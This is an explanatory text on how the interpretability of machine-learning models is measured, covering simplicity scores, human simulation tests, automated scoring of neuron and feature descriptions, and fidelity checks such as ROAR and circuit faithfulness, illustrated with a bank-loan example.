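The logarithm also makes the score reflect how hard a program is to find. A systematic search through all programs needs roughly 2^length(p) × t steps to reach a given program p that runs for t steps, and the logarithm of that number is length(p) + log(t). A computer could therefore calculate Kt in principle, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, although the search would take far too long for anything but tiny programs.

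Kt partly answers the recipe objection, because a program that rebuilds a network must contain the training data, which counts towards the program's length. But Kt gives very little weight to time for a measure of what people can do. A billion steps add only 30 bits, but would take a person more than 30 years at one step per second.

### Features, interactions and bends

A developer can also measure simplicity without fitting a tree. In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) proposed three measures that work on any model because they need only its predictions. The measures are based on splitting a prediction into an average, a separate effect for each feature (an input such as age or income), and a remainder caused by features acting together.

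To count the features a model uses, the program takes some examples and, for each feature, replaces its values with values from other examples and checks whether any prediction changes. The bank's model uses six of its ten features. The question about moving house changes the decision in only one row in eight, so a test on ten random rows would miss it about a quarter of the time. With 50 rows, the chance of missing it falls to about one in 800.

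Interaction strength is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the features' separate effects, added together, do not account for. A value of 0 means each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. For the bank's model, counting each row once, the separate effects account for 63% of the variation in decisions, so interaction strength is 0.37, compared with 0.25 for the three-question rule.

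That second figure shows how much the result depends on which output is graded. The rule gives an applicant one point for each favourable answer and approves anyone with at least two. The total is a sum of the separate points, so its interaction strength is 0. The interactions appear only when the cut-off turns the total into a decision, although a clerk would have little trouble following that step.

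Main effect complexity measures how much the separate effects of a model's features curve. The program draws each effect as a curve, approximates it with straight segments, and counts the parameters that the segments need. It then averages these counts, giving more weight to features that affect the predictions more. A straight line scores 1. The approximation only has to capture 95% of the curve's variation, so small wiggles don't raise the score.

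Molnar and colleagues used the measures to search for models that predict the quality of white wine, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical and physical properties. The search produced 27 models, each of which was better than any other on at least some combination of accuracy and simplicity. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Model | Average error | Features used | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength |
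|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, up to 8 questions deep | 0.41 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees, up to 3 questions deep | 0.52 | 11 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, while this support vector machine behaves like a weighted sum of features. Neither the support vector machine nor the single tree is simpler on every measure. The support vector machine has linear effects and no interactions, so 11 weights and a constant describe it, but the single tree uses only four of the wine's properties.

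These measures are most useful for deciding how far to trust a chart of one feature's average effect. The chart describes nearly every case when interactions between features are weak, but when they are strong, a feature can raise the prediction for some people and lower it for others, so its average effect may not match its effect on anyone.

Measures such as main effect complexity are less reliable as grades for simplicity, because they don't take the model's form into account. On a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a decision tree at most two questions deep scored 3.0. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees, scored 1.7, though most people would find the small tree far easier to follow. The tree scored higher because straight lines fit its abrupt steps badly, while the forest's averaging smooths its curves.

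*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses a later set of measures, including the number of effects that change direction. According to the paper, a model with low scores on all of them can still be complex, but it is much easier to interpret than one with high scores.

### Grading by computational difficulty

Complexity theory offers a different way to grade models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proposed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that one class of models is more interpretable than another if explaining its decisions takes less computation. They made this exact by choosing specific questions that someone might ask about a decision.

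Suppose the bank approves an applicant over 25 who has a regular income and a clean payment record but wants a large loan. One question is how few answers would have to change to reverse the decision. Here, one is enough, since the bank would reject the same applicant without a regular income. Another question is how small a sufficient reason can be, where a sufficient reason is a set of answers that settles the decision regardless of the others. For this applicant, the smallest one consists of three answers, which are having a regular income, having a clean payment record and being over 25.

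A third question is how many ways of filling in the missing answers lead to approval. If the bank knows only that someone has a regular income and a clean record, there are 256 ways to complete the form, and 224 of them lead to approval.

A computer can answer all this for the bank by reading through the table. But with 100 questions, the table would have about 10³⁰ rows, so the computer has to use the model's structure instead. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the analysis from single decisions to whole models. In the combined results below, "easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

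| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses one decision | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason for one decision | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest set of features that settles every decision | Easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions that lead to approval | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

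The other labels are complexity classes. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. A #P-complete problem requires counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem in the table is harder than an NP-complete one because even checking a proposed sufficient reason for a network is coNP-complete.

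The smallest change that would flip the verdict is easy to find in a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. The computer ranks the features by how far changing each one would move the total towards the other verdict, then changes them in that order until the verdict flips. In a decision tree, it works back from the endpoints, recording the fewest changes needed to reach each verdict. Neither method works for neural networks in general, because a network can represent any logical formula, so questions about the network can be as hard as solving the formula.

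These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't establish which of the two is easier. Barceló and colleagues found that linear models are better for finding sufficient reasons and trees are better for counting completions. They acknowledge that the ranking depends on the chosen questions and don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

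Bassan and colleagues found that, surprisingly, a whole tree or network can be easier to explain than one of its decisions, because a single decision can have an enormous number of equally short explanations. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least five favourable answers out of ten. If an applicant has ten favourable answers, any five of them guarantee approval and fewer do not, so the decision has 252 smallest sufficient reasons.

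A model as a whole, by contrast, has exactly one minimal set of features that determines every decision. A computer can find it by starting with all the features and dropping each one that isn't needed to determine the decisions. The order doesn't matter, so the bank's model always ends up with the same six questions. If the model is a network, testing whether a feature can be dropped is hard, but the method needs only one test per feature, and existing programs for verifying networks can attempt these tests.

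Linear models show the opposite pattern. Explaining one decision is easy because a computer can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. Finding out whether a feature with a small weight ever matters is harder, because the computer must determine whether some combination of the other features brings the total close enough to the cut-off for that feature to change the decision. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

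Researchers have since applied this approach to other models, including sums of separate feature effects in *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and combinations of several models in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025). Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the complexity of finding circuits, the groups of parts in a network that produce a particular behaviour. This shifts the analysis to how a network calculates, which matters more to an engineer than what it decides. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for automated ways to find circuits with provable guarantees.

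The grades are defined by the worst case for a whole class of models, so a bank can't use them to tell whether its own network is hard to explain. "Easy" also means easy for a computer, so a decision tree with a million questions gets the same grade as one with three.

They also rest on unproved assumptions. An NP-complete task is hard only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Showing that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete task is harder than the NP-complete ones requires a stronger assumption of the same kind.

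Another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already failed. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with its size. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis lost that support. The classifications in the table still hold because they don't depend on it, but an NP-complete grade is no longer a good reason to expect exponential running times.

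Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones. They showed, for example, that finding the smallest change is harder for a certain type of network with 36 layers than for the same type with six. This result requires its own assumption, that each level of the W(Maj) hierarchy, a series of problem classes, is harder than the one before, so it is less secure than the comparison between networks and trees.

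### A better score without a clearer model

Training a model to improve a simplicity score may improve the score without making the model any easier to understand. Every score described here leaves something out, and training reinforces any change that lowers the loss.

Tree regularization penalizes a network based only on its recorded answers, so two networks that give the same answers receive the same penalty, however differently they calculate them. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint objects that the method makes a network's outputs resemble a tree's without giving the network a tree-like structure.

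The penalty also doesn't measure fidelity. If the bank's reference set contains very few young renters who have just moved, the fitted tree will probably be the three-question rule, with an average path length of about 2.5. The network would keep its exception, and removing it would not lower the penalty.

In an extreme case, a network that no short tree can imitate could get the best score. Suppose a network approves everyone who answers "yes" to an even number of the ten questions. A tree that leaves out even one question predicts the network's decisions no better than a coin toss. With a few hundred reference applicants, and at least five at each endpoint, a tree can't use all ten questions for every applicant. Its branches would therefore be useless on new data, and pruning would remove most or all of them, bringing the average path length close to zero. No bank would train this network,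 because it would be bad at judging loans, but smaller irregularities could go unpenalized in the same way. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the network and the tree would help.

The estimator is another weak point. Training uses its estimate instead of the true path length, so it can push the weights towards values for which the estimate is too low. Retraining the estimator on recent weights reduces this risk, and Wu and colleagues reported that the estimates followed the true values during training.

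The measures from Molnar and colleagues can be gamed with a cruder trick. The bank could encode all ten answers as a single number from 0 to 1,023 and give the model only that number. With one feature and therefore no interactions, the model would score perfectly on two of the three measures. Main effect complexity would reveal the trick, because the curve would jump up and down many times. This is a good reason to report several measures together and to check what the features mean before counting them.

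Even an accurate score for simplicity may not match what people find easy. Flint points out that people reason comfortably about social situations that would take a very long description, but need training to follow parts of abstract algebra that can be described in a few lines. He suggests measuring the shortest description of a model using concepts a particular person already has, without counting the length of those concepts' definitions. A loan officer who already thinks in terms of "risky tenants" might then need only a few words for the bank's exception, while a new clerk would need all three conditions. The same model would get a different grade for each of them, and nobody could work out either grade from the model alone.

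## How is it tested whether people can follow a model?

Researchers measure simulatability with a simulation test. A person studies a model or an explanation of it, then predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's outputs, even when those outputs are wrong.

The score means little on its own, because people can often predict a model fairly well with no explanation at all. Researchers therefore compare it with the score of people who saw no explanation, or with the same people's score before they saw one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as this difference:

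Utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, no explanation)

Suppose the bank tests its loan officers on applicants drawn evenly from the 1,024 rows. The network refuses 576 of those rows, so an officer who knows only that refusals are more common can score 56.25% by always predicting "refuse". An officer who applies the three-question rule scores 93.75%. The rule's utility is the difference between the two scores, 37.5 percentage points. If the bank tested only young renters who have just moved, the officer with the rule would score 50% and the one who always predicts "refuse" would score 100%, so the rule's utility would be −50 points.

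### Predicting an output or predicting a change

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an input, the model's output and usually an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

The second task tests whether someone knows what a decision depends on. Suppose an officer learns that the bank approved a homeowner's large loan "because of a regular income and a clean payment record". The officer can predict that the bank would refuse the same person without a regular income, but wouldn't know about the exception for young renters who have just moved.

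Some early tests were too easy to pass. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three studies tested people on cases that had already been explained to them, and an explanation often gives away the model's output. Another study let people skip cases, which favours explanations that cover only a few. People can also score well by solving the task themselves, since a good model usually gives the right answer too. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the model was wrong on half.

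### Running a model by hand

The most direct test is to have people run the model themselves. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models gave a yes-or-no answer based on two, three or five meaningless numbers, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. People saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with boxes for each multiplication and sum.

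After working out an answer, participants saw the same input with one number changed and had to give the new answer. For the worksheet models, they could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them. Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried properly.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
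|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question and 25% of the time on both. People did better than guessing in every case except the changed input for the neural network, where their score of 54% was indistinguishable from it. Many could follow the network's worksheet without learning how its answer depended on the input. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant.

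Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needed to reach its answer. Each question in a decision tree takes three operations: looking up a number, checking whether the path has ended and making a comparison. The endpoint takes two more, so a path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32.

People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. According to the abstract, accuracy also fell as operations increased, but this trend was clear only for decision trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the failures could be due to size or to something specific to networks. The bank's network, with 176 multiplications, is even larger.

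### A visible model and its mistakes

People usually want to understand a model so that they know when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a simpler, visible model helps with this, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a model that used two features and others saw one that used eight. For half of each group, the formula was visible. The two-feature formula was:

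Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predicted prices, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, people who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula.

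Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The model was more accurate on average than they were, so they would have done better to copy it. People with the visible model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

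A third experiment measured trust by how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5. This measure also showed no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

People estimated the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1.516 million because each bathroom adds $350,000. People with no model to consult gave much lower estimates. The most surprising result was that, in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed exactly where the error came from.

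This effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they learned about the model. It returned in the fourth, but disappeared again when people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd apartment because the formula overloaded them with information. The results fit that idea, but the warning would probably have helped whatever the cause, because it told people what to look for.

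The participants were members of the public with a few minutes' practice. A data scientist checking the same formula might well spot the problem, and the researchers used the formula to design the misleading apartment. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that showing its staff how a model works will help them catch more errors.

### Which explanations improved prediction?

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of models that people could not read directly. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from census-style records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

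- LIME fits a small weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input and lists the features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a word, under which the prediction will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar example that the model has stored.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

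The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and ten of them took a second test with different material. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. The counterfactual test also had one round before the explanations and one with them. The table shows the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

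| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and even these were imprecise. LIME's gain on income records, for example, had a margin of error of almost nine points. With 20 comparisons, about one should pass the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation worked. The study also had no control group that repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same material twice. The study is weak evidence for any one method, but it better supports the conclusion that large, dependable gains are hard to find.

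In one example, explanations did little to help people predict how a model would judge an altered film review. The model had rated the original review, which called the film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the verdict became negative. One explanation method, Anchor, had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive verdict, which didn't help people predict the verdict once that word was gone. Another, LIME, gave all the words so little weight that changing three of them seemed unlikely to matter. Only 7 of the 13 predictions people made with explanations were right.

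Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's output better after explanations they had rated highly. Composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve people's predictions. A developer who only asks users whether an explanation is good could therefore choose one that doesn't help them predict what the model will do.

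### Replacing the person with a language model

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for automated substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to take simulation tests and compared their results with those of Hase and Bansal's participants. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare language models' written explanations of their own answers with explanations based on measuring which inputs mattered.

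Automation matters most for the parts inside a network, because there are too many for people to examine. A neuron is one of the network's intermediate units, and it produces a number, its activity, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to describe neurons and score the descriptions:

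1. GPT-4 receives passages that make a neuron active and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Suppose a neuron has the description "words about banking", and the text is "The bank refused the loan yesterday".

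| | The | bank | refused | the | loan | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The actual values average 3 and the predicted values average 2. Subtracting these averages gives −3, 3, 0, −3, 6, −3 for the actual activity and −2, 4, −2, −2, 4, −2 for the prediction. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 54. The squares of the two sets add up to 72 and 48, so the correlation is:

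r = 54 / √(72 × 48) ≈ 0.92

A perfect match would score 1. The narrower description "the word *loan*" would lead to a prediction of 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0 and a score of 0.77. "Words about time" would lead to a prediction of activity only on "yesterday" and a score of −0.39. Doubling every prediction would not change any of these scores, because correlation measures how well the patterns match, regardless of scale.

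OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, and reported in its announcement that just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most descriptions scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. A low score doesn't always mean that a better description exists, since a neuron may respond to several unrelated things that no short phrase covers.

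### Newer scores and their agreement with people

Researchers now often score features instead of neurons. They extract these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few active features at a time. They hope each feature will represent a single concept.

One autoencoder can have millions of features, so cost matters. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced predicting exact activity with easier yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads a description and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that their system, Delphi, cut costs about 150-fold, and that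 Delphi and OpenAI's original method dominate current practice.

The two scores can reveal different faults. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers. The description "the word *bank*" could score well in fuzzing, where the right word is marked, but worse in detection, because it also fits passages about money. Such scores measure only fidelity, or how "faithful" a description is, as Paulo and colleagues put it.

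Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. For such features, they proposed intervention scoring, which artificially activates a feature and measures how much easier it becomes to infer the description from the model's output.

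In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a recent example of these methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% correctly for a model designed to have few active neurons at a time, and 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. The paper cites earlier work as evidence that such scores align closely with human judgements, but gives no figure for the agreement.

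For image models, the evidence is much stronger. People in the original test see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the same task to a program that measures how similar two images look. The program calculates how much more each new image resembles the strong examples than the weak ones. If Δ₊ is this difference for the correct image and Δ₋ is the difference for the other, the probability of a correct choice is:

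p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

The constant α sets how strongly a difference in resemblance affects the choice. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 tasks.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked the score against a dataset of more than 130,000 human responses introduced in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The correlation was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole-model averages. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so even a perfect score could have reached a per-unit correlation of only about 0.82.

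They then used the score to predict which units people would find easy or hard. From the units nobody had tested in each of two models, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave the task to 236 people. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easiest and the low-scoring ones hardest. This is good evidence that the score can replace people on this task, but the task uses only images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly. Someone could pass it without knowing how the unit responds to everything in between.

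### High scores from untrained networks

A score can match human judgement and still be a poor measure of what a network has learned. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their score to 835 image models and found that the less accurate models tended to score higher. They saw the same pattern within models during training. The less accurate models may indeed have units that are easier to recognise, but a developer who trained a model to raise the score could end up with a worse model.

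An untrained network is a stricter check, since it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models, then had a language model describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores were similar in many settings, particularly with the larger models.

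The descriptions of the random networks could still be right. One feature was active on the word "small", and its description was about adjectives of size. A random network can carry information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to individual words. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's internal code with new random noise every time the word appeared, scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

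Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks using entropy, which measures how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over four. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different words but still matched their descriptions. In random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. This supports their view that autoencoders can find something real in trained models, even though the average score does not show it.

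Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, although each score came from a single training run. In a separate test on artificial data, where they knew the true features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features in the more realistic setting. So readable features can be a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

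### Scoring a description without reading it

The choice of test passages can also inflate a score. Researchers often include many passages that activate a neuron strongly, because its activity is rare in ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its descriptions on randomly chosen fragments as a check. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) went further for image models, comparing predicted with actual activity on all 10,000 test images.

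The layout of a test can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of features. The site had trimmed most of the activating passages so that the strongest activity fell on the middle token, the ninth of 17. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule was 97.9% accurate, while the language models that read the descriptions were 83.8% accurate.

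Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the site's code. If some marks were in random positions, the rule would still reach 88%. The same approach would work in the banking example, where always predicting activity on the fifth word scores 0.77 without any description. Chen found little sign that the language models themselves exploited the layout, but only 16 test items per model could have revealed this.

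Chen recommends two controls. One is to report the best score a rule can reach without reading the description. The other is to shuffle the descriptions, so that each feature gets one written for a different feature, and check that the score drops sharply. On ordinary text cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones.

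A random network's "small" feature could pass both controls, because the feature's description does help predict its activity. Researchers who want to credit a score to what the model has learned therefore also need an untrained network for comparison. Jev's correlation of 0.331 is far above its control but still weak, so those descriptions left most of the variation in the features' activity unexplained.

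## How is an explanation checked against the model it explains?

People's predictions show whether an explanation is usable. To find out whether it is true of the model, researchers have to test the model itself. They compare its outputs on many inputs with what the explanation implies, or they change something in the input or inside the network and check whether the result matches.

### Agreement between a surrogate and its model

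A surrogate is the easiest explanation to check because it gives its own outputs. Its fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which it and the model give the same output. The bank's three-question rule has a fidelity of 93.75% on the table's rows.

Now suppose a broker sends the bank 1,000 applicants, all with at least two of the three favourable answers, and 50 of them are young renters who have just moved. The network approves 950 people and refuses 50. The rule approves everyone, so it gets every refusal wrong. Its fidelity is still 95%, slightly higher than on the table and the same as that of a rule that ignores the answers and always approves.

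One correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the rule and the network would match if each approved at its usual rate but independently of the other. On the table, the rule approves 50% of rows and the network 43.75%, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4375 + 0.5 × 0.5625 = 0.5, and κ = 0.4375 / 0.5 = 0.875. For the broker's applicants, chance agreement is 0.95, the same as the actual agreement, so κ is 0. Reporting fidelity separately for approvals and refusals is even plainer, and gives 100% and 0% for these applicants.

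Some surrogates imitate a model only around one input. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested on students, builds such a local surrogate as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input and record the model's output for each.
2. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
3. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, so that errors on the heaviest copies count most.

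LIME fits a simple model g that keeps Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² small, where f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy of the input, and π(z) is that copy's weight.

The network approves a large loan for a homeowner over 25 who hasn't moved recently and has a regular income and a clean payment record. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the formula "income + record − 1" exactly matches the network's decision for this applicant and for all ten copies that differ in one answer, so its local fidelity is 100%. If any score above one half counts as an approval, the formula is right for 54 of the 56 applicants who differ from this one in at most two answers, or 96%. On the whole table it is right for only 768 rows, or 75%, mainly because it ignores that a small loan can make up for a missing income or a bad record.

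The weights LIME fits depend on how wide a neighbourhood it uses. The 100% is a fair grade for an explanation of this one approval, but would be badly misleading as a grade for an account of the bank's lending policy.

### Deleting inputs, retraining and randomizing

Many explanations are lists of scores for how much each input contributed, such as a photograph with the "important" pixels highlighted. Because such a list makes no predictions to compare with the model's, the usual check is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far the output changes. If the scores are accurate, the output should change more than it does after deleting the same number of inputs at random.

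Deletion can miss an input that matters if other inputs make up for its absence. If an applicant over 25 has all three favourable answers, reversing any one of them leaves the approval in place, so deleting one answer at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike the training data. Most image networks were not trained on photographs with grey squares over the important parts, so they may fail because of the squares and not because of what the squares cover. In 2018 Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on images with grey squares, the squares themselves no longer cause it to fail. On image data, Hooker's group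 found that several popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

For the bank, removing the income question and retraining would cut the best possible accuracy to 78% of rows, while removing one of the four irrelevant questions would leave it at 100%. But if the form also asked about a salary account, and the answers always matched those about income, the retrained network would recover all its accuracy from the duplicate. Income would then look unimportant even if the original network relied on it. ROAR tests what information the data hold, using a different network from the one that needed explaining. The retrained network can also learn from the blanks themselves. If a method deletes income for people the network approves and age for people it refuses, the empty field reveals the decision.

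An easier check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the model learned. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite a well-known 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that a then-popular class of methods for highlighting pixels was insensitive to whether the network had been trained. A highlight can trace a bird's outline using only the photograph, so a convincing highlight need not reflect anything the network learned. Failing this test is strong evidence against an explanation, but passing it proves little, because random highlights would change too.

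In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same ideas to newer kinds of explanation. Heap and colleagues ran a randomization test using random language models, whose features earned nearly normal scores for their descriptions. Researchers now also delete parts of the network itself, which is a common way to check a claimed circuit.

### Switching off the rest of the network

A circuit is a small part of a network that a researcher claims performs a particular task. To test the claim, the researcher switches off the rest of the network and checks whether the circuit still performs the task.

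A much-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which examined how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper proposes a circuit of attention heads, the units that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

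Let F be the model's average score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. For the full model M, F is 3.56. The paper sets three requirements for a circuit C, in which K is any group of heads in the circuit, v is a single head, and the sign ∖ means "with these parts switched off":

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.
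- Minimality: for each v, there should be some K without v for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness in this sense compares outputs, so it is a kind of fidelity. The GPT-2 circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46, recovering 87% of the model's performance.

The completeness criterion is needed because networks have redundant parts. If a network contains two identical circuits and either is enough, one alone would be perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation. GPT-2 has similar redundancy. When the researchers switched off all the name movers they had found, F dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

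They included these backup heads in the circuit and then tested completeness. Switching off random groups of heads, or all heads of one type, affected the circuit and the model about equally. But a search for the groups that affected them most differently found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. A cruder circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so it would have ranked higher if faithfulness were the only test.

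Minimality was easier to achieve. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K, though some heads changed it only slightly.

Recent papers often express faithfulness and completeness as ratios. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses these, where m is the score and ∅ is the network with everything switched off:

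Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

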